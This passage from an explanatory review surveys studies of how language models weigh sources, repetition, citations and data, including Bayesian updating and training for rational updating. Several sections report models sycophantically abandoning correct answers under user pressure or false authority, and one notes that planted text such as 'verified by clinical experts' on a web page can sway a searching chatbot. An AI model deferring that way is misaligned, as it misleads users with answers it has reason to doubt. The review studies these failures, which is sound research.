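| Phi-4-Reasoning | 69.5% | 68.2% | 66.5% | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3% | 64.7% | 61.7% | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 43.4% | 34.1% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 25.7% | 47.7% | 39.8% | 35.6% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 27.2% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 29.8% | 44.5% |

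In the first three rows, more senior sources misled the models more. Many models also became more confident in their answers after a senior person endorsed a wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length were about as easy to mislead as the others.

In the last two rows, wrong advice raised scores. A student's wrong advice raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score by 22 points, and a physician's raised Phi-4's by 17. Wrong advice can't teach a model the right answer, so the scoring may have mishandled some replies to the plain questions. The algebra scores are another reason to doubt the scoring. Gemma-2-9B solved 87% of the original school problems in the test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, but only 30.3% of the algebra problems here. All 11 models scored between 18% and 36% on algebra without an endorsement. Mammen and colleagues found the greatest susceptibility in mathematics, but a model that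 barely does better than guessing has little basis for rejecting a professor's answer.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) avoided this problem by counting only trivia questions that a model had first answered correctly. They added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", with a wrong answer in place of [X]. Seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, switched to the wrong answer on 45 to 88% of these questions. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before. Although every note named the same wrong answer, the five open models changed the fewest answers after a hedged suggestion and the most after a "verified source".

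Mammen and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models, in their *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent the text as a model reads it. They took 100 questions and wrote four correct answers to each, in the style of people of different rank. They used the average difference in activations between the highest and lowest ranks as a *steering vector* for expertise. Subtracting this vector while a model was working made the model more accurate when a source endorsed a wrong answer, though the size of the improvement varied between models. Adding the vector made low-ranking sources more persuasive.

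It is less clear that this solves the problem. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical questions and found that a wrong hint from a senior source erased the internal representation of the correct answer late in processing. Adjusting the activations with an averaged vector did not reliably restore it, and written reasoning restored it only partly. Kumar and Chopra had more success with trivia questions. In three families of open models, removing the activations linked to a source's endorsement reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 65 to 80 percentage points.

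### When following the expert is right

The endorsements in these experiments are wrong far more often than those a user would normally see. A certified physician is usually right about medicine, so a model that ignored physicians would make more mistakes.

The medical results allow a rough calculation of how good an expert has to be. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.5% alone, 98.1% when the physician endorsed the right option and 31.6% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. If the physician is right with probability p, the model's expected accuracy is

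0.981 × p + 0.316 × (1 − p)

The model would score above 69.5% whenever the physician is right more than about 57% of the time, and about 91% with a physician who is right 90% of the time. Its deference would improve its answers in most clinics, even though it looks alarming in the table.

The trivia results can be defended in a similar way. A model can't check its memory of a date by reasoning more, so it should usually defer to a carefully checked reference work, even though it will sometimes abandon a correct answer.

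But the prompt contained only the word "verified", with no evidence that anybody had verified anything. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model gives extra weight to a source named in text, anyone who can write that text can claim the same weight. For example, a seller of the supplement could put "verified by clinical experts" on a web page, and a chatbot that searches the web would read it.

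The best evidence of overweighting therefore comes from problems that a model can solve using only the prompt. Bajaj and Tiganj's passage questions are good evidence because the models answered nearly nine in ten correctly on their own and the experts offered no reasons. Their multi-step reasoning questions are almost as good, although some steps depend on remembered facts. The algebra results don't show overweighting, because the models could not solve the problems. The medical results fall in between, because Phi-4-Reasoning gave up many correct answers, but some of these may have been guesses that it was right to abandon.

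Models can also judge a source sensibly when they have its track record. In an experiment in Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), two people in an invented village forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models rated a new forecast as more credible when it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the gap should be about 40 points, so most of the models favored the better forecaster by too little.

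Five of the six also trusted the better forecaster more about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a fever. They gave his claims about spirits almost no extra weight, which is reasonable because skill at predicting a river is little evidence of knowledge about spirits.

Guan tested models on statements that were meaningless by design. People in an earlier study rated such statements 4.34 on a seven-point scale when they came from a scientist and 3.69 when they came from a spiritual guru. Models tended to prefer the spiritual leader when the statement used New Age language and the scientist when it used physics language. Neither speaker gave evidence, so the models were responding to how well the speaker suited the vocabulary.

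### Which sources models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the source of a claim affects a model's answer. The researchers created 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same invented person, place or thing but differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. No training text could contain the answer, so the source was the only basis for choosing between the tables. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer in 13 open models.

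The models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, who were nearly equal. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both groups of individuals. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These results don't show that the models gave too much weight to the source. The source was the only evidence available, and a civil registry is a better guide to someone's nationality than an anonymous account.

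Models do much worse with real websites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular news site had given a figure that was a third, half, one, two or three times the true value. The 132 sites had reliability ratings from earlier research.

Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. Asking a model to rate the site's reliability before it answered helped somewhat.

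A model can favor a government's claims over a stranger's even if it can't identify which of two news sites is more accurate. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that preferences for particular sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple instructions often failed to remove them.

### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a majority of weak sources could outweigh a strong one. They set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' side in three ways. The table shows how much each version changed the models' preference on average, compared with a single user against the agency.

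| Social media side | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.04 |
| Two users, with the same table printed once for each | 33.90 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.17 |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer in the first two cases but kept the government's in the last. Printing the table twice changed their preference by about 30 points, even with no new source. Crediting the second copy to another user added only about 4 more, so the models' apparent respect for a majority was mostly an effect of repeated text.

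A second copy adds no evidence, because it would match the first whether or not the claim was true. The same applies to experts who all repeat one textbook. A second user adds evidence only if she found the answer independently.

This matters for any chatbot that reads the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) studied 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were outside their sample. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or licensed material.

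They then showed four models false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical ones. Phi-4's acceptance rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

A note explaining that all the reports reprinted one wire story had little effect on the two smaller models, which still accepted 74% and 82% of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none after the note. That is too few, because one report is still some evidence, and Pro had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report. The note may have acted partly as a hint to reject the claims. Pro was also easier to fool when the reports were worded differently. It accepted all the claims after three such reports,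 and still accepted 36% when a note said they were rewrites of one story.

Ten identical reports persuaded Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 less than three did. Llama 3.2 also accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, although a model of the same name and size favoured the repeated table in the test by Schuster and colleagues. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two answers, while Metales and colleagues asked whether one claim was true.

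*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds signs that most models are sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources. But *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two studies in which models recognised that reports shared an origin, or that a source was unreliable, and did not always use that information. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which several documents paraphrasing one argument could outweigh documents that offered separate support.

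Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. Training Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to answer a prompt with a repeated table as it would have answered without the repetition worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. It also worked for kinds of source that were not in the training examples. However, the tests used the same tables and forced choices as the training, so the result may not carry over to ordinary web pages.

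### What makes a web page convincing

A real web page has a topic, a tone and perhaps a list of references, as well as a source. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on these features in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*. They collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave models one extract that answered yes and one that answered no, and told them to use only that text. An extract's *win rate* was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the same answer as the extract.

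The team edited the extracts and measured the win rates again. The win rate rose substantially when they added a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question. It stayed the same or fell when they added scientific references or rewrote the text in a neutral tone. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

The first result clearly shows models giving weight to words that carry no evidence, since a statement that a page is relevant is not evidence about aspartame. The result for references is harder to criticise, because a language model had inserted them and they supported nothing, so the models were not wrong to ignore them. The models tested were all from 2023, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. Among the unedited extracts, those more similar to the question had a higher win rate in every model except GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4, the strongest of the group,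 relied less on similarity.

Later studies complicate each of these findings. Filtering documents by relevance can be useful. In the medical experiment in *Unanimously Wrong*, irrelevant documents had almost no effect. A model makes mistakes when it treats a page as relevant just because the page's text says so.

Citations do affect newer models. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models with 220,564 prompts and found that adding a citation, real or invented, increased errors. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Citations therefore don't simply make claims more believable to the models, since that should have reduced errors on true claims. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

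Wan and colleagues found that making a page sound more confident did little to make it more persuasive, but Kumar and Chopra found that a one-line note changed many more answers when it was worded more firmly. The model had more to read in the first test, where each page came with several hundred words of content and a rival page. The note gave only an answer and a name for its source.

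## Experiments that give models data

Researchers who give a model a table of results, instead of a note that names an answer and a source, leave the model to work out the conclusion itself. They can then compare its reply with what the figures support. If they generated the figures themselves, they also know exactly what probability the model should report.

### Data with a known right answer

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave current models invented records, each with a few yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. The models had to estimate the probability of a "yes" for a new case. That probability depended only on how many of the features were present. If 30 of the 50 records with two features present ended in "yes", the right answer for a new case with two present was 60%. When each record listed five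 features, a model was given 300 records.

Training text contains no opinions about records that a program has just generated, so a model can do well here only by using the data. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors when there was at most one feature and they could reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors when there were five features.

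The team also asked each model to make decisions with stated costs, and divided the resulting loss into two parts:

total loss = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability

Suppose the supplement has a 60% chance of helping someone, and taking it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 70%. A model that reports 80% and recommends the supplement has misread the data. A model that reports 60% and recommends it anyway has read the data correctly but hasn't used the result. A model that reports 80% and advises against the supplement has made both errors but still gives the right advice, and its decision probably didn't depend on the probability it reported.

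Models that handled the simple problems perfectly lost points on harder ones mostly because they got the probabilities wrong. GPT-5.5 without written reasoning made poor decisions even on the simplest problems. When Sun and colleagues told it the probability, it chose the best action 87.0 to 89.9% of the time. With a medium amount of reasoning, it did so reliably.

Some of the wrong probabilities may come from a different but reasonable reading of the records. The prompt didn't say that only the number of features mattered, so a model could have used only the records with exactly the same features as the new case. Two of five features can be present in ten different combinations, so about five records would match instead of 50. The errors were smaller when the team scored the answers by this rule.

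### A table against a written summary

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, tested whether a model follows a set of figures or a written summary when the two conflict. They built each problem from a hidden series of risk values between 0 and 1:

1. A program decides whether the risk at a target time will be high (above 0.5) or low, and picks a value well away from 0.5.
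2. It works backwards from that value to produce 16 readings, one per minute, which follow a slight trend with some random noise.
3. A template turns a series into a summary of its starting level, trend and final level, without giving any numbers.

The program creates a conflict by generating a second series with the opposite outcome and writing the summary from that one. The model has to predict whether the risk will be high or low from the first series' numbers and the second's summary, only one of which points to the right answer.

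The researchers tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were very accurate when given only the correct source. When the sources conflicted, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Llama and Mistral were also slightly worse at reading the numbers when given no text, which may explain part of their preference for the text.

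Neither preference was a mistake in itself, because nothing in these prompts showed which source was right. Nearly all the models also gave more weight to whichever source came last, which is harder to defend because both sources covered the same 16 minutes. When the sources conflicted, changing the order of the answer options, or whether "A" stood for high or low, moved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points. With a single source, the same changes moved it by only about one point.

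In other versions, the prompt did give a reason to prefer one source. When the sources covered different periods, the models usually followed the more recent one, which is sensible because risk changed gradually. They paid less attention to signs that a source was unreliable. For a summary, the sign was a note that it came from partly corrupted data. For a series, half of the readings were replaced with blanks. The note is a better reason for doubt than the blanks, which are a weak one because the eight remaining readings out of 16 still show clearly whether the risk is near 0.1 or 0.9.

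The version most relevant to separating data from testimony added a forecast from an outside tool. The forecast was always wrong, but the prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations. This caused the worst failures in the study. When the observations came before the forecast, Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero, although they could read the same observations almost perfectly without the forecast. Llama and Mistral were much less affected by it.

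Given the observations, a model should have ignored this forecast unless the tool was better at interpreting them, and the tool was plainly worse. The last reading was usually above 0.8 or below 0.2, and the forecast was on the other side of 0.5 by at least 0.15. For the forecast to be right, the risk had to move by about half the scale or more in one minute, when it had been moving by about 0.05. However, Carletti and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and the models are much smaller than current chatbots. GPT-5.5 improved a great deal when it could reason, so larger models with time to reason might reject such a forecast.

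### Kinds of evidence, and ways to measure confidence

Kim and colleagues, who found that flawed explanations raised accuracy, also tested changes to genuine passages that supported the right answers to science, trivia and mathematics questions. They removed about half the sentences, replaced every sentence with a false one, added false sentences, or swapped in a passage about a different question.

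They measured confidence in three ways: asking the model to state its confidence as a number, reading the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and asking the same question repeatedly to see how often it gave the same answer. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, using its stated confidence.

| Material added | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
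| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Genuine passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half the genuine passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Genuine passage plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage about another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence on all three measures. Contrary evidence did not reliably lower it; the only significant drop was in GPT-4o's stated confidence. Irrelevant passages generally lowered both confidence and accuracy, though those from a completely different field did less harm than those from the same field.

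In a separate test, the team varied the strength of the evidence. They compared passages citing a respected source with ones citing an anonymous post, recent findings with older ones, and a controlled experiment with a casual witness. Stronger evidence raised models' stated confidence and made their repeated answers more consistent, but it did not raise the probability they assigned to the answer's wording. A model could therefore pass or fail this test depending on how the researchers measured its confidence.

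The failure with contrary evidence is less clear than it seems, because the team recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. In one illustration, a false passage leads a model to say with 80% confidence that animal cells get energy from chloroplasts instead of mitochondria. Its confidence in mitochondria must have fallen to 20% or less, but the average includes the 80%. Bayes' rule describes how confidence in one fixed claim should change, so a better test would ask about mitochondria before and after the model reads the passage.

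The genuine passages also nearly state the answer. If a model reads that animals use mitochondria to convert food into energy, it only has to copy the word "mitochondria". These results are therefore better evidence about how models use statements than about how they use measurements.

GPT-4o barely lost accuracy when false sentences appeared next to genuine ones, and Kim and colleagues think it favoured the sentences that matched what it had already learned. This preference would help when a model had learned the truth, but it would also make a model more likely to repeat a common mistake after reading a passage that corrected it.

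### Figures far from the prior answer

*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, measured this kind of resistance. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Each question came with a passage that gave an answer wrong by a small or large amount. The models replaced a correct prior answer with the wrong one in the passage more than 60% of the time. But they accepted a figure less often the further it was from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their prior answer.

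Some of this resistance is rational. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that the highest safe dose of a drug is 20 mg, 10% that it is 30 mg, and 0.1% that it is 200 mg. Suppose also that web pages give the right dose 95% of the time, and that the errors are spread evenly over 20 wrong doses. If a page gives 30 mg, the model's probability for 30 mg should rise from 10% to 98%. If the page gives 200 mg, the probability for 200 mg should rise from 0.1% to only 28%, because the page is more likely to be wrong than right.

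The calculation assumes that the 0.1% is well founded. If the model learned it from a thousand copies of one mistaken leaflet, it will reject a correct page in the same way. *ClashEval* can't distinguish these cases because it altered correct figures. A complementary test would use questions where the common answer is wrong and the passage is right.

A model's resistance to contrary data should also weaken as it sees more independent observations. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). The models started with a biased expectation about a coin but came to follow Bayes' rule after seeing many flips. An imaginary coin is an easy case, though, because the training text doesn't contain many articles defending a belief about it.

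### When the prior answer predicts the change

Most of these tests need a known right answer, but one needs only the rule that a model's present confidence must equal its expected later confidence, averaged over the possible outcomes. If a model's updates follow this rule, knowing its starting confidence should not help anyone predict whether that confidence will rise or fall. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

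He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a measurement. For each question, they recorded a model's confidence b before some reasoning and the change Δb afterwards. They then fitted a straight line across all the questions:

Δb = M × b + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score:

M = Σ (Δb − average Δb)(b − average b) ÷ Σ (b − average b)²

For a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, M should be close to zero. If M is positive, claims that start with high confidence tend to gain more confidence, or lose less, than claims that start with low confidence. If M is 0.10, a claim that starts at 80% gains on average 5 percentage points more than one that starts at 30%. The researchers call this pattern *belief entrenchment*.

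They tested six models on forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper. For each paper, the models received the abstract, the reviews and the replies. GPT-4o rated how confident each stage of the reasoning sounded. The table gives the scores when the models reasoned in writing with no special instructions.

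| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every score except GPT-4o's for forecasts is statistically significant. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average score across all the tests was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with none, and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to their first view. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

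Errors by GPT-4o as a judge probably don't explain the positive scores. If it rated a starting view too high by chance, the next rating would usually be lower, which would push M down. A more plausible alternative explanation is that models start with cautious wording. A model that would settle on 80% might open with a balanced sentence that sounds like 60%, and one that would settle on 20% might open with a sentence that sounds like 40%. The rated confidence would then move away from 50% even if the model weighed the evidence without bias.

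The results on forecasts are evidence against this innocent explanation. He and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate in settings with scores further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. They found no such link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are inconsistent.

However, a model that never changed its confidence would get a Martingale Score of exactly zero, the same as a perfect reasoner. The score also provides little evidence about how models respond to new data, because He and colleagues mainly studied changes in confidence during a model's own reasoning. Showing a model both a favourable and an unfavourable trial of the supplement would address both problems.

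Another version of the test changes the order of the data. Shuffling a set of coin flips doesn't change the evidence about the coin, so it shouldn't change the conclusion. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, reports that language models pass such tests only in part, because their predictions change with the order of the examples.

### Training models to update

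Developers can also train models to update better. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user chose. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model has to infer from the choices which of these the user cares about.

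There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a simple program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all of them as equally likely, and after each round it drops those that don't fit the user's choice. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), Google's account of the work, reports that this program, the Bayesian Assistant, recommended the right flight 81% of the time by the last round. The language models did much worse, and most hardly improved after the first round. Asking the models to write out their reasoning or extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much.

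When the users were 500 real people, the original models did well from the start but still didn't learn from the users' choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute the early success to people's predictable tastes, such as preferring cheaper flights. A model that relies on what most people want can therefore seem to understand a user, unless that user's tastes are unusual.

The team then trained three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in two ways. One set of copies learned to name the flight the user chose, and the other learned to name the flight the Bayesian Assistant recommended, even when that recommendation was wrong. Both kinds of training helped, but copying the Bayesian Assistant worked better. Models trained this way agreed with it about 80% of the time.

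Wrong guesses can be better training data than right answers, because a right answer may depend on information the model doesn't have. Suppose a user cares only about duration, and their first choice is both the shortest flight and the cheapest. In the next round, the right answer is the shortest flight, however expensive it is, but nothing in the conversation has yet shown that price doesn't matter. A model trained on right answers learns to produce a conclusion without the evidence for it. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always depends on the choices so far, so a model can copy it reliably only by using them too.

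A model's final answers might agree with the Bayesian Assistant's even if the model doesn't keep track of the user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this tracking inside the trained models, mainly a version of Gemma 2. Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after training on right answers. The researchers could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from the activations in its middle layers, and this estimate was closer to the correct one after Bayesian teaching. They found almost no sign of such an estimate in the original model.

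When they also altered these internal estimates, the Bayesian-taught model's recommendations changed somewhat. Transferring its estimates into the other model raised that model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, though not to the Bayesian-taught model's level. The training therefore seems to have taught more than a habit of giving similar answers, although the internal estimates account for only part of the model's behaviour.

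The gains carried over to flights with between two and eight features, to choosing hotels, and to a shopping task with real products, though models trained directly on the shopping task did better at it. Van Steenkiste and Linzen describe the result as reasoning that works across domains, but all these tasks involve inferring what someone wants from what they choose. The results don't show that a model trained on flights would interpret a sleep trial better, or give up a popular belief when the data contradicted it. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the method would help larger models or those trained to reason at length.

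Sun and colleagues found narrower gains when they used reinforcement learning. They rewarded some models for accurate probabilities, with

reward = 1 − (reported probability − correct probability)²

and others for choosing the best action. Training on probabilities improved the probabilities but not always the decisions. Training on decisions improved the decisions without improving the probabilities, possibly because the models learned a shortcut. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on asking questions in the same format as in training. A model rewarded only for correct verdicts about medicines might likewise learn to give those verdicts without getting better at judging trials.

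Training a model to be consistent is easier than training it to be accurate, because consistency can be checked without knowing the right answer. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on text the models had generated themselves, and the models' degrees of belief gradually became more coherent. But a model's beliefs can be coherent and still be false.

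### Clinical trials and systematic reviews

A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works would usually look for a *systematic review*, in which specialists collect all the relevant trials, judge their quality and, where possible, combine their results. Combining them takes more than counting how many were favourable. Suppose two trials of the supplement, with 40 people each, found a gain of 30 minutes, and the trial of 400 people found none. Reviewers usually weight each trial by one over the square of its standard error, so the large trial gets ten times the weight of each small one. The combined estimate is

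(1 × 30 + 1 × 30 + 10 × 0) ÷ 12 = 5 minutes

with a standard error of about 5.5 minutes. Two of the three trials favour the supplement, but together they give little reason to think that it works.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Christopher Polzak, Alejandro Lozano and colleagues took findings from 100 systematic reviews and tested whether 24 models reached the same conclusions when given the studies the reviewers had used. Larger models were not consistently better, models that wrote out their reasoning did not necessarily do better than those that didn't, and extra training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy. Most models did worse as the studies got longer. They were also overconfident, and all of them were less sceptical of poor-quality findings than the reviewers were.

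The models were responding to the studies they were given, but their lack of scepticism is a failure to weigh evidence. A model would respond this way if it relied on each paper's conclusion and gave little weight to how many people took part or how the researchers chose them.

A good score on this test would be harder to interpret. The reviews may be in a model's training text, so the model could match a review from memory without using the studies. The studies also include their authors' conclusions, which the model could repeat instead of reasoning from the results. And a review is itself expert opinion, though it explains its reasoning, so a model that disagreed with one might occasionally be right. Changing the results in the studies would help detect memorisation, because a model that relied on its memory of the review would still give the old conclusion.

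## Experiments that separate argument from evidence

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, the new answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned something from the objection or just gave in. Suppose a model says that a sleep supplement has no effect, then agrees that it works when the user insists. Agreeing would be a mistake if the user had only repeated an opinion, but it could be right if the user had pasted in a large new trial.

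A model shows *factual sycophancy* when it endorses a false claim that it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to believe it. A developer could eliminate factual sycophancy by training a model never to change its mind, but the model would then also ignore good evidence, such as a trial result. A useful experiment therefore has to measure how a model responds to good reasons as well as bad ones.

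### One false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested four large models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The models were Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, always the one that another model found most plausible. They kept the claim the same but changed its source, which was the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

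Every kind of source changed some answers. Credible sources changed far more answers than the user did, and the user changed more than a friend did. The lookup tool was especially persuasive, and for most models a user who reported the tool's answer was nearly as persuasive. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's option.

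In another version, the prompt said that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose, as they should. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If a source is right with probability a and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong options at random, its endorsement favours the option it names over any other by

likelihood ratio = a ÷ ((1 − a) ÷ 9)

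This is 2.25 for the 20% source, 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the endorsed option 2%. The endorsement should raise that 2% to about 4%, 16% or 62%, so the model should switch only for the 90% source. It would be right to switch even though the source happens to be wrong this time. (Real sources are more likely to fall for a tempting option than an absurd one, so the true ratios are somewhat lower.)

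By the same arithmetic, a user who says "I believe the answer is B" without giving a reason should change the model's answer only if users are right more than 84% of the time on questions this hard. A model that often drops a confident answer in response is probably giving the user's opinion too much weight.

### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether less sycophantic models are also worse at accepting corrections. Half of their new test consisted of added questions that the models had initially got wrong, each with a suggestion of the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time.

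The gap between the two rates is 20 points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions much more often, but its adoption rate also depended more on who made the suggestion. The gaps don't show which model was better at telling good suggestions from bad, because each rate combines helpful and harmful suggestions. A model would have an adoption rate of 27% whether it accepted 54% of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones, or 54% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones.

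Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its answers, which would make it harder for anyone to sway. To allow for this, the team compared each model with and without an instruction not to defer to the user. The instruction didn't mention other sources, but it made the models less likely to follow those too. Across the four large models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in following other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

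Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the helpful and harmful changes separately. They asked four small open models a question under four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the question alone.
- **Pressure:** after the model answers, the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?"
- **Evidence:** after the model answers, the next message is a reference note that supports the right answer.
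- **User evidence:** the same note, but starting with "I think".

They then calculated two rates. *Unsupported yielding* is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons under pressure, and *rational updating* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after seeing the note. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Yielding under pressure | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's note |
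|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones with evidence, though the comparison is rough because the questions models get wrong tend to be harder. A model can resist pressure and still accept correction. On algebra word problems, Qwen3-8B gave up only 3.9% of its right answers under pressure but corrected 67.3% of its wrong ones after reading a worked solution.

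Ma and colleagues then tried to suppress the yielding. Their main method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The better reply in each pair kept a correct answer when the user objected. The table shows the change in each rate for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Yielding under pressure | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's note |
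|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Little-known people and places | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Algebra word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On the true-or-false claims, the model's useful updating fell more than its harmful yielding, probably because every training example rewarded keeping the first answer. The model could therefore do well by ignoring whatever came next.

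Across all four models and four sets of questions, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those 12 at least one kind of rational updating got worse. The four cases where yielding did not fall all involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least to begin with. Training on the better replies alone reduced yielding in 13 cases, and updating got worse in nine of them. In one of the worst cases, Llama-3.2-3B yielded 17.6 points less on true-or-false claims but updated 30.4 points less on the notes.

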